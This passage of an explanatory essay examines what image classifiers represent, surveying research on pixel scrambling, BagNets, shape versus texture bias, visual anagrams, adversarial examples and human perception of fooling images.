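The reply therefore succeeds against "only statistical patterns" as a general objection, which would apply equally to every network, however good, but it does not show that any particular network represents dogs. The word "only" is informative when it introduces a specific alternative content, such as "only fluffy texture" or "only grass", because researchers can test which of these a network's states track and use. In the study of identity photographs, for instance, the pattern might have reflected how the two sets of photographs came about rather than anything about the faces.

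### What it takes to represent a picture as a picture

Philosophers also disagree about how pictures represent. On similarity accounts, a picture represents something by resembling it. Sartori (2025), in *Why We Love Pictures (for the Wrong Reasons)*, discusses Meynell's two-step version. Marks on the picture correspond, by geometrical projection, to edges, surfaces and solid shapes in a scene, and the scene resembles what a person would see when looking at the real thing. On interpretation accounts, a picture represents something only under a rule for reading it.

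Sartori's argument for interpretation uses the image of the black hole M87*, which astronomers made from radio signals that telescopes around the world recorded in April 2017. The colours stand for levels of radiation, from black for low to yellow for high, so viewers who judged by resemblance would wrongly conclude that the black hole is a reddish-yellow doughnut. Sartori distinguishes the coloured surface (the carrier) from the heatmap that people get by interpreting it, and both from the black hole itself (the target). To learn from the picture, astronomers take it to refer to the target, pick out the properties it highlights, translate these with a key, such as a scale factor, and attribute the results to the target. Sartori is willing to assume that similarity works for ordinary photographs, in which people can recognise a beagle without a colour key.

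On either account, a picture involves a carrier, something that it shows, and a relation between them. Resemblance alone is not that relation, because resemblance is symmetric. The beagle resembles the snapshot as much as the snapshot resembles the beagle, but the beagle does not represent the snapshot. The early activation maps of a convolutional network keep the layout of the image and so resemble it to some extent, but this resemblance does not show that the network treats the image as a picture of anything.

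To represent a snapshot of a beagle as a picture, a classifier would have to represent the file or print separately from the beagle and track that the file or print shows the beagle. The label "beagle" does not distinguish them. The program's users decide whether to apply the label to the file, the print or an animal on a lawn.

The information condition already causes a problem. Every input to an ordinary classifier is a picture, so if Z is the property of being a picture, Z never varies and H(Z) is zero. I(Z; h) is then zero for every state h in the network, which means that no activation can carry information about whether the input is a picture.

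Researchers could add contrast by including photographs of beagles and photographs of posters that show beagles. A network might then learn to return "poster" for glossy surfaces with straight edges and "beagle" for floppy ears, but it would still have no state representing that the poster shows a beagle. Evidence for such a state would have to come from how the network combines "poster" and "beagle". For example, if a task required it to estimate the size of animals, a ten-metre beagle on a billboard should not raise its estimate for beagles, although the same pixels without the billboard's frame might. The network could also make distinctive errors, such as mistaking a realistic mural for a live dog or a live dog behind a window frame for a painting. A classifier that only has to output a breed name does not need to represent that a poster shows a beagle.

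### Tests that experiments can supply

Researchers can vary the images, change the internal states, or examine the mistakes. The table shows what each method would look for.

| Possible content | Images to compare | Change inside the network | Revealing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and colour | The same beagle in different positions and colours | Alter the state for layout, leave the state for breed | The output fits a layout that the image does not have |
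| Depicted content | Beagles in different light, and cushions in beagle colours | Correct the state for "dog", leave the states for colour | A wrong label that the correction repairs |
| The picture as a picture | Beagles, and posters of beagles | Alter the state for "poster", leave the state for "beagle" | A poster treated as an animal, or the reverse |

The ear unit was a simple case because a single number carried its information. When a feature is spread over many units, researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well on images outside its training set, the activations carry information about the property. But a large probe could compute the property from activations that the rest of the network cannot use in that way. Harding therefore counts only probes that could plausibly stand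 in for the network's later layers, and she suggests that they should be linear and no bigger than necessary.

Her test for use is even stricter, because the change to the activations has to make every such probe less certain about the property in question while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly as they were. No one can train every possible probe or list every other property, so experiments only approximate this standard. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and comparing the effect of an intervention with that of a random change of the same size. The properties to control for may include some that have no familiar name, which is the problem Humphreys raised.

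Correlated properties are a further difficulty. In most photographs, dog shapes, dog fur and grass occur together, so a state that tracks one of them also carries information about the others. Harding mentions a remedy from research on language models, running the experiment on a subset of inputs where the properties do not occur together. For image classifiers, researchers can make such inputs, for instance by giving a dog's outline the texture of a cushion or by cutting a photograph into pieces and rearranging them.

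## Do classifiers use the arrangement of pixels or only local patterns?

Researchers can test a trained classifier by cutting up a photograph and rearranging the pieces. A more drastic procedure is to scramble the pixels of every photograph before training, using the same rearrangement each time. The scrambled photographs look like noise to people, but a fully connected network learns just as well from them as from the originals, which can be explained with a line of algebra.

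### Scrambling every image in the same way

Let x be the list of pixel values that a fully connected network receives, and W the table of its first-layer weights, with one row for each unit. Scrambling the list amounts to multiplying it by a permutation matrix P, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in every row and every column, which moves the numbers to new places without changing them. The transpose Pᵀ, which is the same grid flipped about its diagonal, puts every number back, so PᵀP does nothing. Therefore

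(WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx.

A network with first-layer weights WPᵀ computes from the scrambled image exactly what the original network computes from the original image. The table WPᵀ contains the same weights as W in a different order.

In a 2 by 2 example, the image has a bright left column, and a unit's weights subtract the right column from the left. The permutation moves every pixel except the top left one.

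| Position | Original pixel | Original weight | Scrambled pixel | Moved weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The original image gives 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. In the scrambled image, the bright pixels sit in opposite corners and no longer form a column, but the moved weights still give 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the weights stay where they were, the scrambled image gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.

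Training finds the moved weights without anyone telling the program what P is. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel value that the weight multiplies, so the changes move along with the pixels. Let δ be the list of rates at which the loss changes with each unit's sum. On original images the update is W ← W − ηδxᵀ, and on scrambled images it is W′ ← W′ − ηδxᵀPᵀ. If W′ equals WPᵀ before a step, it still does afterwards. The program draws the starting weights at random without regard to position, so WPᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. On average, training on scrambled images therefore goes exactly as well, and so does the labelling of new images, as long as these have undergone the same permutation. (If the program also crops or shifts images during training, it has to do so before the scrambling.)

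The drop from 1.4 to 0 shows that a trained fully connected network depends heavily on the positions of pixels. The network can learn which positions are neighbours only from statistics, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and the same statistics hold between the positions to which P moves those pixels.

If some activation in a fully connected network represents a beagle's outline, then so does the corresponding activation in a twin network trained on scrambled photographs. The twin's activation carries the same information about the beagle and has the same effect on the label, so it meets the information and use conditions for representation, even though nobody could find an outline in the scrambled pixels. A network can therefore represent an arrangement without receiving an input arranged in the same way.

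Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, shuffled the pixels of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, using the same random permutation for every training and test image. Their networks, including a convolutional one, could still fit the training set. But the networks also fitted images of pure noise, and photographs with random labels, where there was nothing general to learn. With random labels, the convolutional network scored 100% on its training images and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Networks can therefore fit a training set by memorising it, and Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy on new images for shuffled pixels.

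On ordinary images, their fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters labelled 53% of new images correctly, and their convolutional network of about the same size labelled 86% correctly. By the algebra above, the shuffling would not change the 53%. The 33-point gap gives a rough idea of how much the convolutional design helps at this scale, although the two networks also differ in depth and other respects.

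### Neighbours and positions

A convolutional layer cannot absorb a permutation in this way, because its filter covers neighbouring pixels and keeps the same weights as it slides. Suppose a row of four pixels reads 0, 0, 1, 1, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The results are 0, 1, 0, which mark an edge in the middle. If the second and third pixels change places, the row reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and the results are 1, −1, 1. To get 0, 1, 0 back, the layer would have to subtract the first pixel from the third, the third from the second, and the second from the fourth, which no single sliding filter can do. The table W for a convolutional layer consists mostly of zeros, with the same few weights repeated at regular intervals, and WPᵀ no longer has this pattern.

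By contrast, a transformer's self-attention treats every vector the same way, so without position embeddings, two images made of the same patches in a different order would get identical scores. With the embeddings, a fixed shuffle of whole patches, applied to every image, does no harm, because the network can learn for each new position the embedding it would have learned for the old one. A fixed shuffle that moves pixels between patches can do harm, because the same matrix converts every patch into a vector.

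In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) tested a network on ImageNet with and without position embeddings, using the patch size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had made standard. The network labelled 82.8% of new images correctly with learned position embeddings and 81.2% without any, so information about the order of the 196 patches raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

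This difference is surprisingly small, and it has two possible explanations. The patches may contain enough evidence for the label regardless of their position. Or the network may recover part of the layout, since self-attention can compare patches and could in principle match their edges, as a person does with a jigsaw puzzle. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues then swapped pairs of pixels, using the same swaps for every image in the training and test sets. Accuracy was 80.5% after 10,000 swaps and 77.5% after 20,000. It fell to 57.6% after 25,000 swaps, when almost every pixel had moved. Swaps between distant pixels reduced accuracy more than swaps between close ones. Even 57.6% is far above chance for a thousand classes, although the scrambled images would look like static to a person. Patterns that people cannot see are evidently enough for a good deal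 of classification. But the loss of 25 points shows that this network, unlike a fully connected one, benefits from having neighbouring pixels in the same patch.

### Transformers on single pixels

Nguyen and colleagues also removed patches. In their single-pixel transformer, each pixel is a separate item in the sequence, with a position embedding that starts out random. A 224 by 224 image would produce 50,176 items instead of 196. Self-attention compares every item with every other, so an image of that size would need about 65,000 times as many comparisons. The experiments therefore used small images.

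The single-pixel networks did slightly better than otherwise identical networks with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. On CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs in a hundred classes, one single-pixel network scored 86.4% and its counterpart with patches scored 83.7%. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the largest pair scored 76.9% and 75.6%, respectively. The usual way of shrinking a photograph computes each new pixel from several neighbouring old ones, which could give a single-pixel network information about neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a cruder method that copies a single old pixel for each new one. A single-pixel network scored 75.6% on these images, and its counterpart with patches scored 70.5%.

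The permutation argument also applies to this design. If P moves a pixel, the embedding of its old position can move with it, so the network works on the same set of vectors as before. A single-pixel transformer should therefore learn just as well from scrambled images. It resembles a fully connected network in this respect, but uses the same weights for every pixel. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this weight sharing explains why removing the patches did no harm while swapping pixels between patches was so harmful.

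After training, however, the network's behaviour did depend on layout. Attention in the early layers concentrated on small groups of pixels. In the examples Nguyen and colleagues show, attention from the central pixel already covered much of the object in the foreground. The single-pixel network also made smaller errors than its counterpart when estimating distances in indoor scenes, a task that depends on spatial relations. So a network can learn spatial relations from the data alone. These results don't show that it needs them to label dogs, since an object's colour may be enough to separate it from the background.

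### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, approached the question from the other side. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They built classifiers that cannot use large-scale arrangement and measured how good such classifiers can get. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. By replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters with filters that cover one position, Brendel and Bethge ensured that no activation depends on more than a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a score for each class from each square and averages the scores:

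score(c) = (1/N) · [s(c, square 1) + s(c, square 2) + … + s(c, square N)].

The model sums the evidence from each square, so a square's position does not affect the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give the model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet that used squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image's area, ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of images. One that used 17-pixel squares did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a celebrated network from 2012. The squares that contributed most to each class partly explain this success. ImageNet's photographs of tench, a large fish, often show an angler holding the fish, and the BagNets recognised tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. They recognised bridegrooms by where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by lettering, which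 they also found on T-shirts.

These results show that classifying ImageNet images requires little information about large-scale arrangement. To see whether ordinary networks use it anyway, Brendel and Bethge compared several of them with their BagNets. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by covering several widely separated parts of an image equals the sum of the losses from covering each part alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, for parts more than 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy on images that an algorithm had scrambled into textures (79.4%, compared with 90.1% on the originals), although people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts. So VGG-16 behaves much like a bag of local features, and later networks do so less.

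Even a BagNet uses the arrangement of pixels to some extent. Its filters respond to how pixels are placed within a square 33 pixels wide, which can contain an eye or a beak.

### When shape and texture conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures that four convolutional networks had all classified correctly. They then used a style-transfer program to apply the textures to the objects, producing 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose a category.

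The standard measure of the outcome is shape bias:

shape bias = (decisions for the shape's class) / (decisions for the shape's class + decisions for the texture's class).

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula leaves out answers that match neither class. A network that follows shape on 20 images out of 100 and texture on 60 has a shape bias of 25%, and so does a network that follows shape on 2, texture on 6 and neither on the other 92. The score measures a preference for shape over texture, so a network can score high while recognising few shapes. According to Geirhos and colleagues, many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

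A further experiment traced the preference for texture to the training data. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. They also trained BagNets on the stylised photographs. The version limited to squares 9 pixels wide had the correct label among its top five for 10% of stylised images, compared with 70% of ordinary ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 79% on the same test. A convolutional network can therefore combine information over longer distances, but ordinary ImageNet training rarely requires it.

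Later networks often have a higher shape bias. Nguyen and colleagues measured 56.7 for a standard vision transformer and 57.2 for a single-pixel one, and they put convolutional networks at about 20. But there is reason to doubt that these scores measure the use of shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background of images with conflicting cues, leaving it inside the object's outline. This raised shape bias considerably across 86 unchanged networks, by about as much as training on stylised images does.

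### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict experiment on several grounds. Style transfer carries over colour and bits of outline along with the texture. It also covers the background, so evidence for the texture's class fills more of the image than evidence for the shape's class. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues add that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, even if the network depends more on another cue in ordinary photographs.

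They weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and recorded how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape too. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of the same observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

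| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weak and almost three quarters under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, came closest to people.

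The comparison between cues is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of its shape. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore arise because the shuffle is the stronger intervention. However, they found similar patterns with other ways of suppressing each cue, and when they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best on the images that kept only shape.

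Shuffling the tiles also breaks up local patterns that cross the seams between them. Each tile in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible squares 33 pixels wide lie entirely inside one tile. The shuffle would therefore disturb most of the evidence that even a BagNet uses, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a network needs the relations between tiles or adds up patterns a little smaller than a tile. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling introduces block-like artefacts. They also note that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may have prepared the better networks for the test.

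The dispute is partly about the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region with the same statistics throughout, so for them a picture of many bottles side by side is a texture of bottles. Burgert and colleagues define it as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. A classifier that responds to short stretches of outline, wherever they occur, could count as biased towards texture on the first definition and reliant on shape on the second. The two papers are closer on arrangement than their titles suggest, because both describe a ResNet-50 with basic training that depends mainly on how pixels are placed over short distances.

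The people in the experiment hardly needed the overall layout either. They kept 96.5% of their accuracy when photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so a network that does well on such images doesn't necessarily work differently from people.

Burgert and colleagues also applied the method to images other than everyday photographs. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended more on colour. These networks all had the same architecture, ResNet-50. A general claim that convolutional networks use shape, or texture, is therefore likely to be wrong for some of them.

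### The same pieces in a different order

A classifier can use local shape without representing spatial arrangement, at least if that means the arrangement of an object's parts. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) gives the example of a rabbit, which may be identifiable by its ears alone. The ears are a local property rather than a configural one, which depends on how several parts are placed relative to each other.

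Psychologists have doubted for some time that networks classify objects by their overall shape. Burgert and colleagues list a 2018 article by Baker and three co-authors, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, among the studies that found networks rely too much on local texture. In 2022, Baker and Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, which keeps most local contours but breaks up the overall figure. They concluded that deep networks fail to capture the configural side of human shape perception, and *Learning Object Focused Attention* reports that the same is true of vision transformers. Doshi and colleagues object that the flip leaves symmetrical shapes unchanged and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

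Their own test uses anagrams. An image-generating program produces 16 square tiles that form one animal in one order and another animal in a different order, for instance a wolf and an elephant. Doshi and colleagues made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both images correctly, so the configural shape score is

(pairs with both labels correct) / (all pairs).

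Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that only counted tiles would give both images the same label, so it would score 0%.

| Network | Configural shape score | Correct pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | 12 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 61.1% | 44 |
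| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 77.8% | 56 |

The BagNet could use the small patterns that form where two tiles meet, but they did not help it much, so they probably do not explain how the other networks identified the animals. The best networks in the study did nearly as well as the people Doshi and colleagues tested. The vision transformer trained on labels and the one trained on captions had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts.

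Shape bias is also a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score, so a network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning how parts fit together.

A network that gets 56 pairs right must be using something beyond the tiles, but low scores are harder to interpret. All the anagrams are imitation paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained on photographs might fail because they look unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues had raised the same worry about testing networks on silhouettes and line drawings. The configural score also has a correlation of 0.81 with a network's tolerance of noisy images, as one would expect if it partly measured how well a network handles unfamiliar pictures. A ResNet-50 that gets 12 pairs right may therefore be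 more sensitive to arrangement than its score suggests.

To find out how, Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' activations for different images. In one of the best networks, early-layer activations were most alike for two images with the same tiles, even if the images showed different animals. By the last layers, activations were most alike for two images of the same animal, and sharing tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, activations were most alike for images with the same tiles in every layer.

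They also restricted attention in DINOv2 so that each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps. The configural score fell sharply, especially when they restricted the middle layers. Blocking attention to only those nearby patches had little effect. The first restriction mattered less in the vision transformer trained on labels, whose score was already low. This is evidence, which label counts alone could not provide, that DINOv2 uses information from distant parts of an image. However, the intervention cuts off every kind of long-range information at once, so DINOv2 might tell the wolf from the elephant by the whole outline or by a single relation between two distant parts, such as the position of an ear relative to a leg.

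## Do classifiers rely on patterns that people do not see?

Some changes to an image are too small for people to notice but still alter a classifier's label. In the best-known case, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Images altered on purpose to make a classifier go wrong are called adversarial examples. They suggest that classifiers may respond to something in ordinary photographs that people overlook. Researchers disagree about whether classifiers are picking up information in the photographs or malfunctioning.

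### How to fool a classifier

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit that keeps it small. Under one common measure of size, which Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe, no pixel value may move by more than ε on the scale from 0 to 255. Another measure adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the square root. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t lowers L(x + δ, t) instead.

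Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a unit takes in all 150,528 numbers of a colour image, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker raises each number by one brightness step (1/255) where the weight is positive and lowers it by the same amount where the weight is negative, the unit's sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. This arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because real networks are more complicated and less linear classifiers do not resist attacks any better.

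Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that most early guesses about adversarial images were wrong. Researchers expected an attack to work only on the network it was designed for, but many attacks transfer to other networks, which often return the same wrong label. This is especially hard to explain if each network has merely learned its own accidental quirks. Attacks also work on physical objects. Stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign, and patterned glasses led face-recognition software to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

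### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks succeed because classifiers have learned something true about the data. In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

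E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over images. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature that clearly passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust.

For example, if dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, muzzle length might score 0.5 on the first average and 0.4 on the second, which makes it robust. A fine ripple in the brightness might score 0.6 on the first and −0.3 on the second. Ordinary training rewards only the first score, so it would favour the ripple, and an attacker could then use the ripple to make the classifier label dogs as cats.

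These definitions do not mention people. A feature is non-robust if it fails the second test, which happens when small changes can reverse it, whether or not anyone can see it. Ilyas and colleagues also call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans", and Buckner treats this as the meaning of the term, but the connection to human vision needs separate evidence.

### Training on labels that look wrong

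The main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a new class t and ran a targeted attack, altering the image in 100 small steps so that the network would assign it to t. They saved the altered image with the label t. They limited the total change to a distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size is about two brightness steps out of 255 per number. To a person, the images therefore looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong.

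In one version of the new training set, the program chose t at random. In the other, t was always the next class on the list, so every dog had the label "frog". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
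|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the alterations had been noise to which only the first network responded, the new networks would have learned nothing about real frogs and would have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. Although lower, the 43.7% score is stronger evidence, because dog shapes are always labeled "frog" in that training set. A network that learned only the shapes a person can see would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned something in the altered dog photographs that ordinary frog photographs also contain, even though the shapes alone predicted the training labels perfectly.

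A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both training sets with a network that had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training) and so relied little on non-robust features. Networks trained on these sets scored only 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-class labels. The networks trained on next-class labels had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

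In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues constructed training images that kept mainly the features that a robust network uses. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% under a weak attack. For a network trained the same way on the original photographs, the figures were 95.3% and 4.5%. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends largely on what the training images contain, and removing the fragile features lowers accuracy on normal images.

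The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built attacks that fool a network but from which new networks learn nothing useful, and these do look like malfunctions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features in its activations than it has units. This need not conflict with the relabelling result, because features that share units could also be predictive.

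### Surface statistics

Two years before the relabelling experiment, Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, looked for unseen patterns without using attacks. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of regular waves of brightness. Slow waves carry the broad layout, and rapid waves carry fine detail. They made one copy of CIFAR-10 without the most rapid waves and another without a random tenth of all waves, the same ones in every image. The copies looked somewhat blurred or discoloured, but the objects remained easy to recognise. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer convolutional network.

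| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on images without rapid waves | Tested on images without random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without rapid waves | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without random waves | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three together | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on the original images made more than four times as many errors when the rapid waves were missing. The images still contained enough information, since a network trained without rapid waves had an error rate of only 7.1% on them. So the first network depended on fine detail that it did not need. The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points, and a network with fewer than half as many layers had nearly the same gap.

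Jo and Bengio conclude that deep networks tend to learn surface statistics "rather than higher-level abstract concepts", but their results do not fully support this claim. Even in the worst case, the network labelled about 66% of the images correctly in a task with ten classes. Training on all three sets nearly closed the gap. They dismiss this improvement as superficial robustness to varying statistics, but offer no test that would distinguish such robustness from having learned the concept. They also relied on sample images to show that people can recognise filtered images, and did not measure anyone's accuracy. A later paper, *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019), describes the same finding more moderately, attributing networks' ability to generalise partly to what an image means and partly to surface regularities.

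### Asking people to guess the machine's label

Psychologists can test whether people fail to see the patterns that classifiers use. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018; journal version 2019) showed people strange images and asked them to guess what a machine had called each one. Many were "fooling images", which a program had built from scratch until a network confidently assigned them to a class. In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

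The hardest images resembled coloured television static. On each trial, participants saw eight of these images, a label such as "robin", and five photographs of robins. They then picked the image that matched best. Zhou and Firestone report that 81% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, and that participants also picked each of the eight images for its own label at above-chance rates.

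The 81% is the share of people who did better than chance, by any margin, not the share of answers that matched the machine's. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the average participant agreed with the network on 29% of the static images, or about 2.3 out of eight, where guessing would give one. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, with 48 images and 48 labels, 88% of participants were above chance, but average agreement was 10%. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine in that experiment. The same method gives about 46% for eight images with eight options, so the baseline for the 81% is about 46%, not zero.

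Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments in which they varied the labels people could choose from. One fooling image shows a fluorescent orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano with over 99% confidence, from a thousand possible labels. When the alternatives were random labels, people agreed with the network on 50% of such images. When the alternatives also fit the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement across the ten images fell to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. For images resembling television static, which the researchers generated themselves, agreement was at chance, and no individual image scored significantly above it.

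The two teams disagree less about the facts than about their significance. People can recognise some of what the network responds to, mostly colour and simple shapes, which is enough to narrow down the possible labels but not to settle on one. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, and that networks may not. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to return a label. This would explain why the labels for some fooling images seem reasonable in hindsight, but not the labels for the new static images, in which people found no resemblance.

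Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that this might be due to the limits of the eye rather than a different way of recognising objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that some attacks change only an object's colour or pose, and that people see these changes but ignore them.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes as subtle as the panda's. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, side by side and with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph might show something else. An attack had pushed one version towards "cat". The other contained the mirror image of the same alteration, which is equally strong but has little effect on a network. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps per pixel value. In three such experiments, each with about 390 participants,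 people's choices leaned in the network's direction by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, and the effect grew with the size of the change.

This bias is small compared with the effect on a network, whose label changes outright. But it means that human vision registers some of these patterns, and a forced choice can reveal this even when people would describe the two pictures as the same.

### Shortcuts and the hospital in the X-ray

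People can see some of the patterns that classifiers use, including some shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with what the label means. Dujmović and colleagues describe an extreme demonstration in which researchers marked the CIFAR-10 photographs in each class with a single pixel that identified the class. Networks trained on these images learned to classify by that pixel and ignored everything else.

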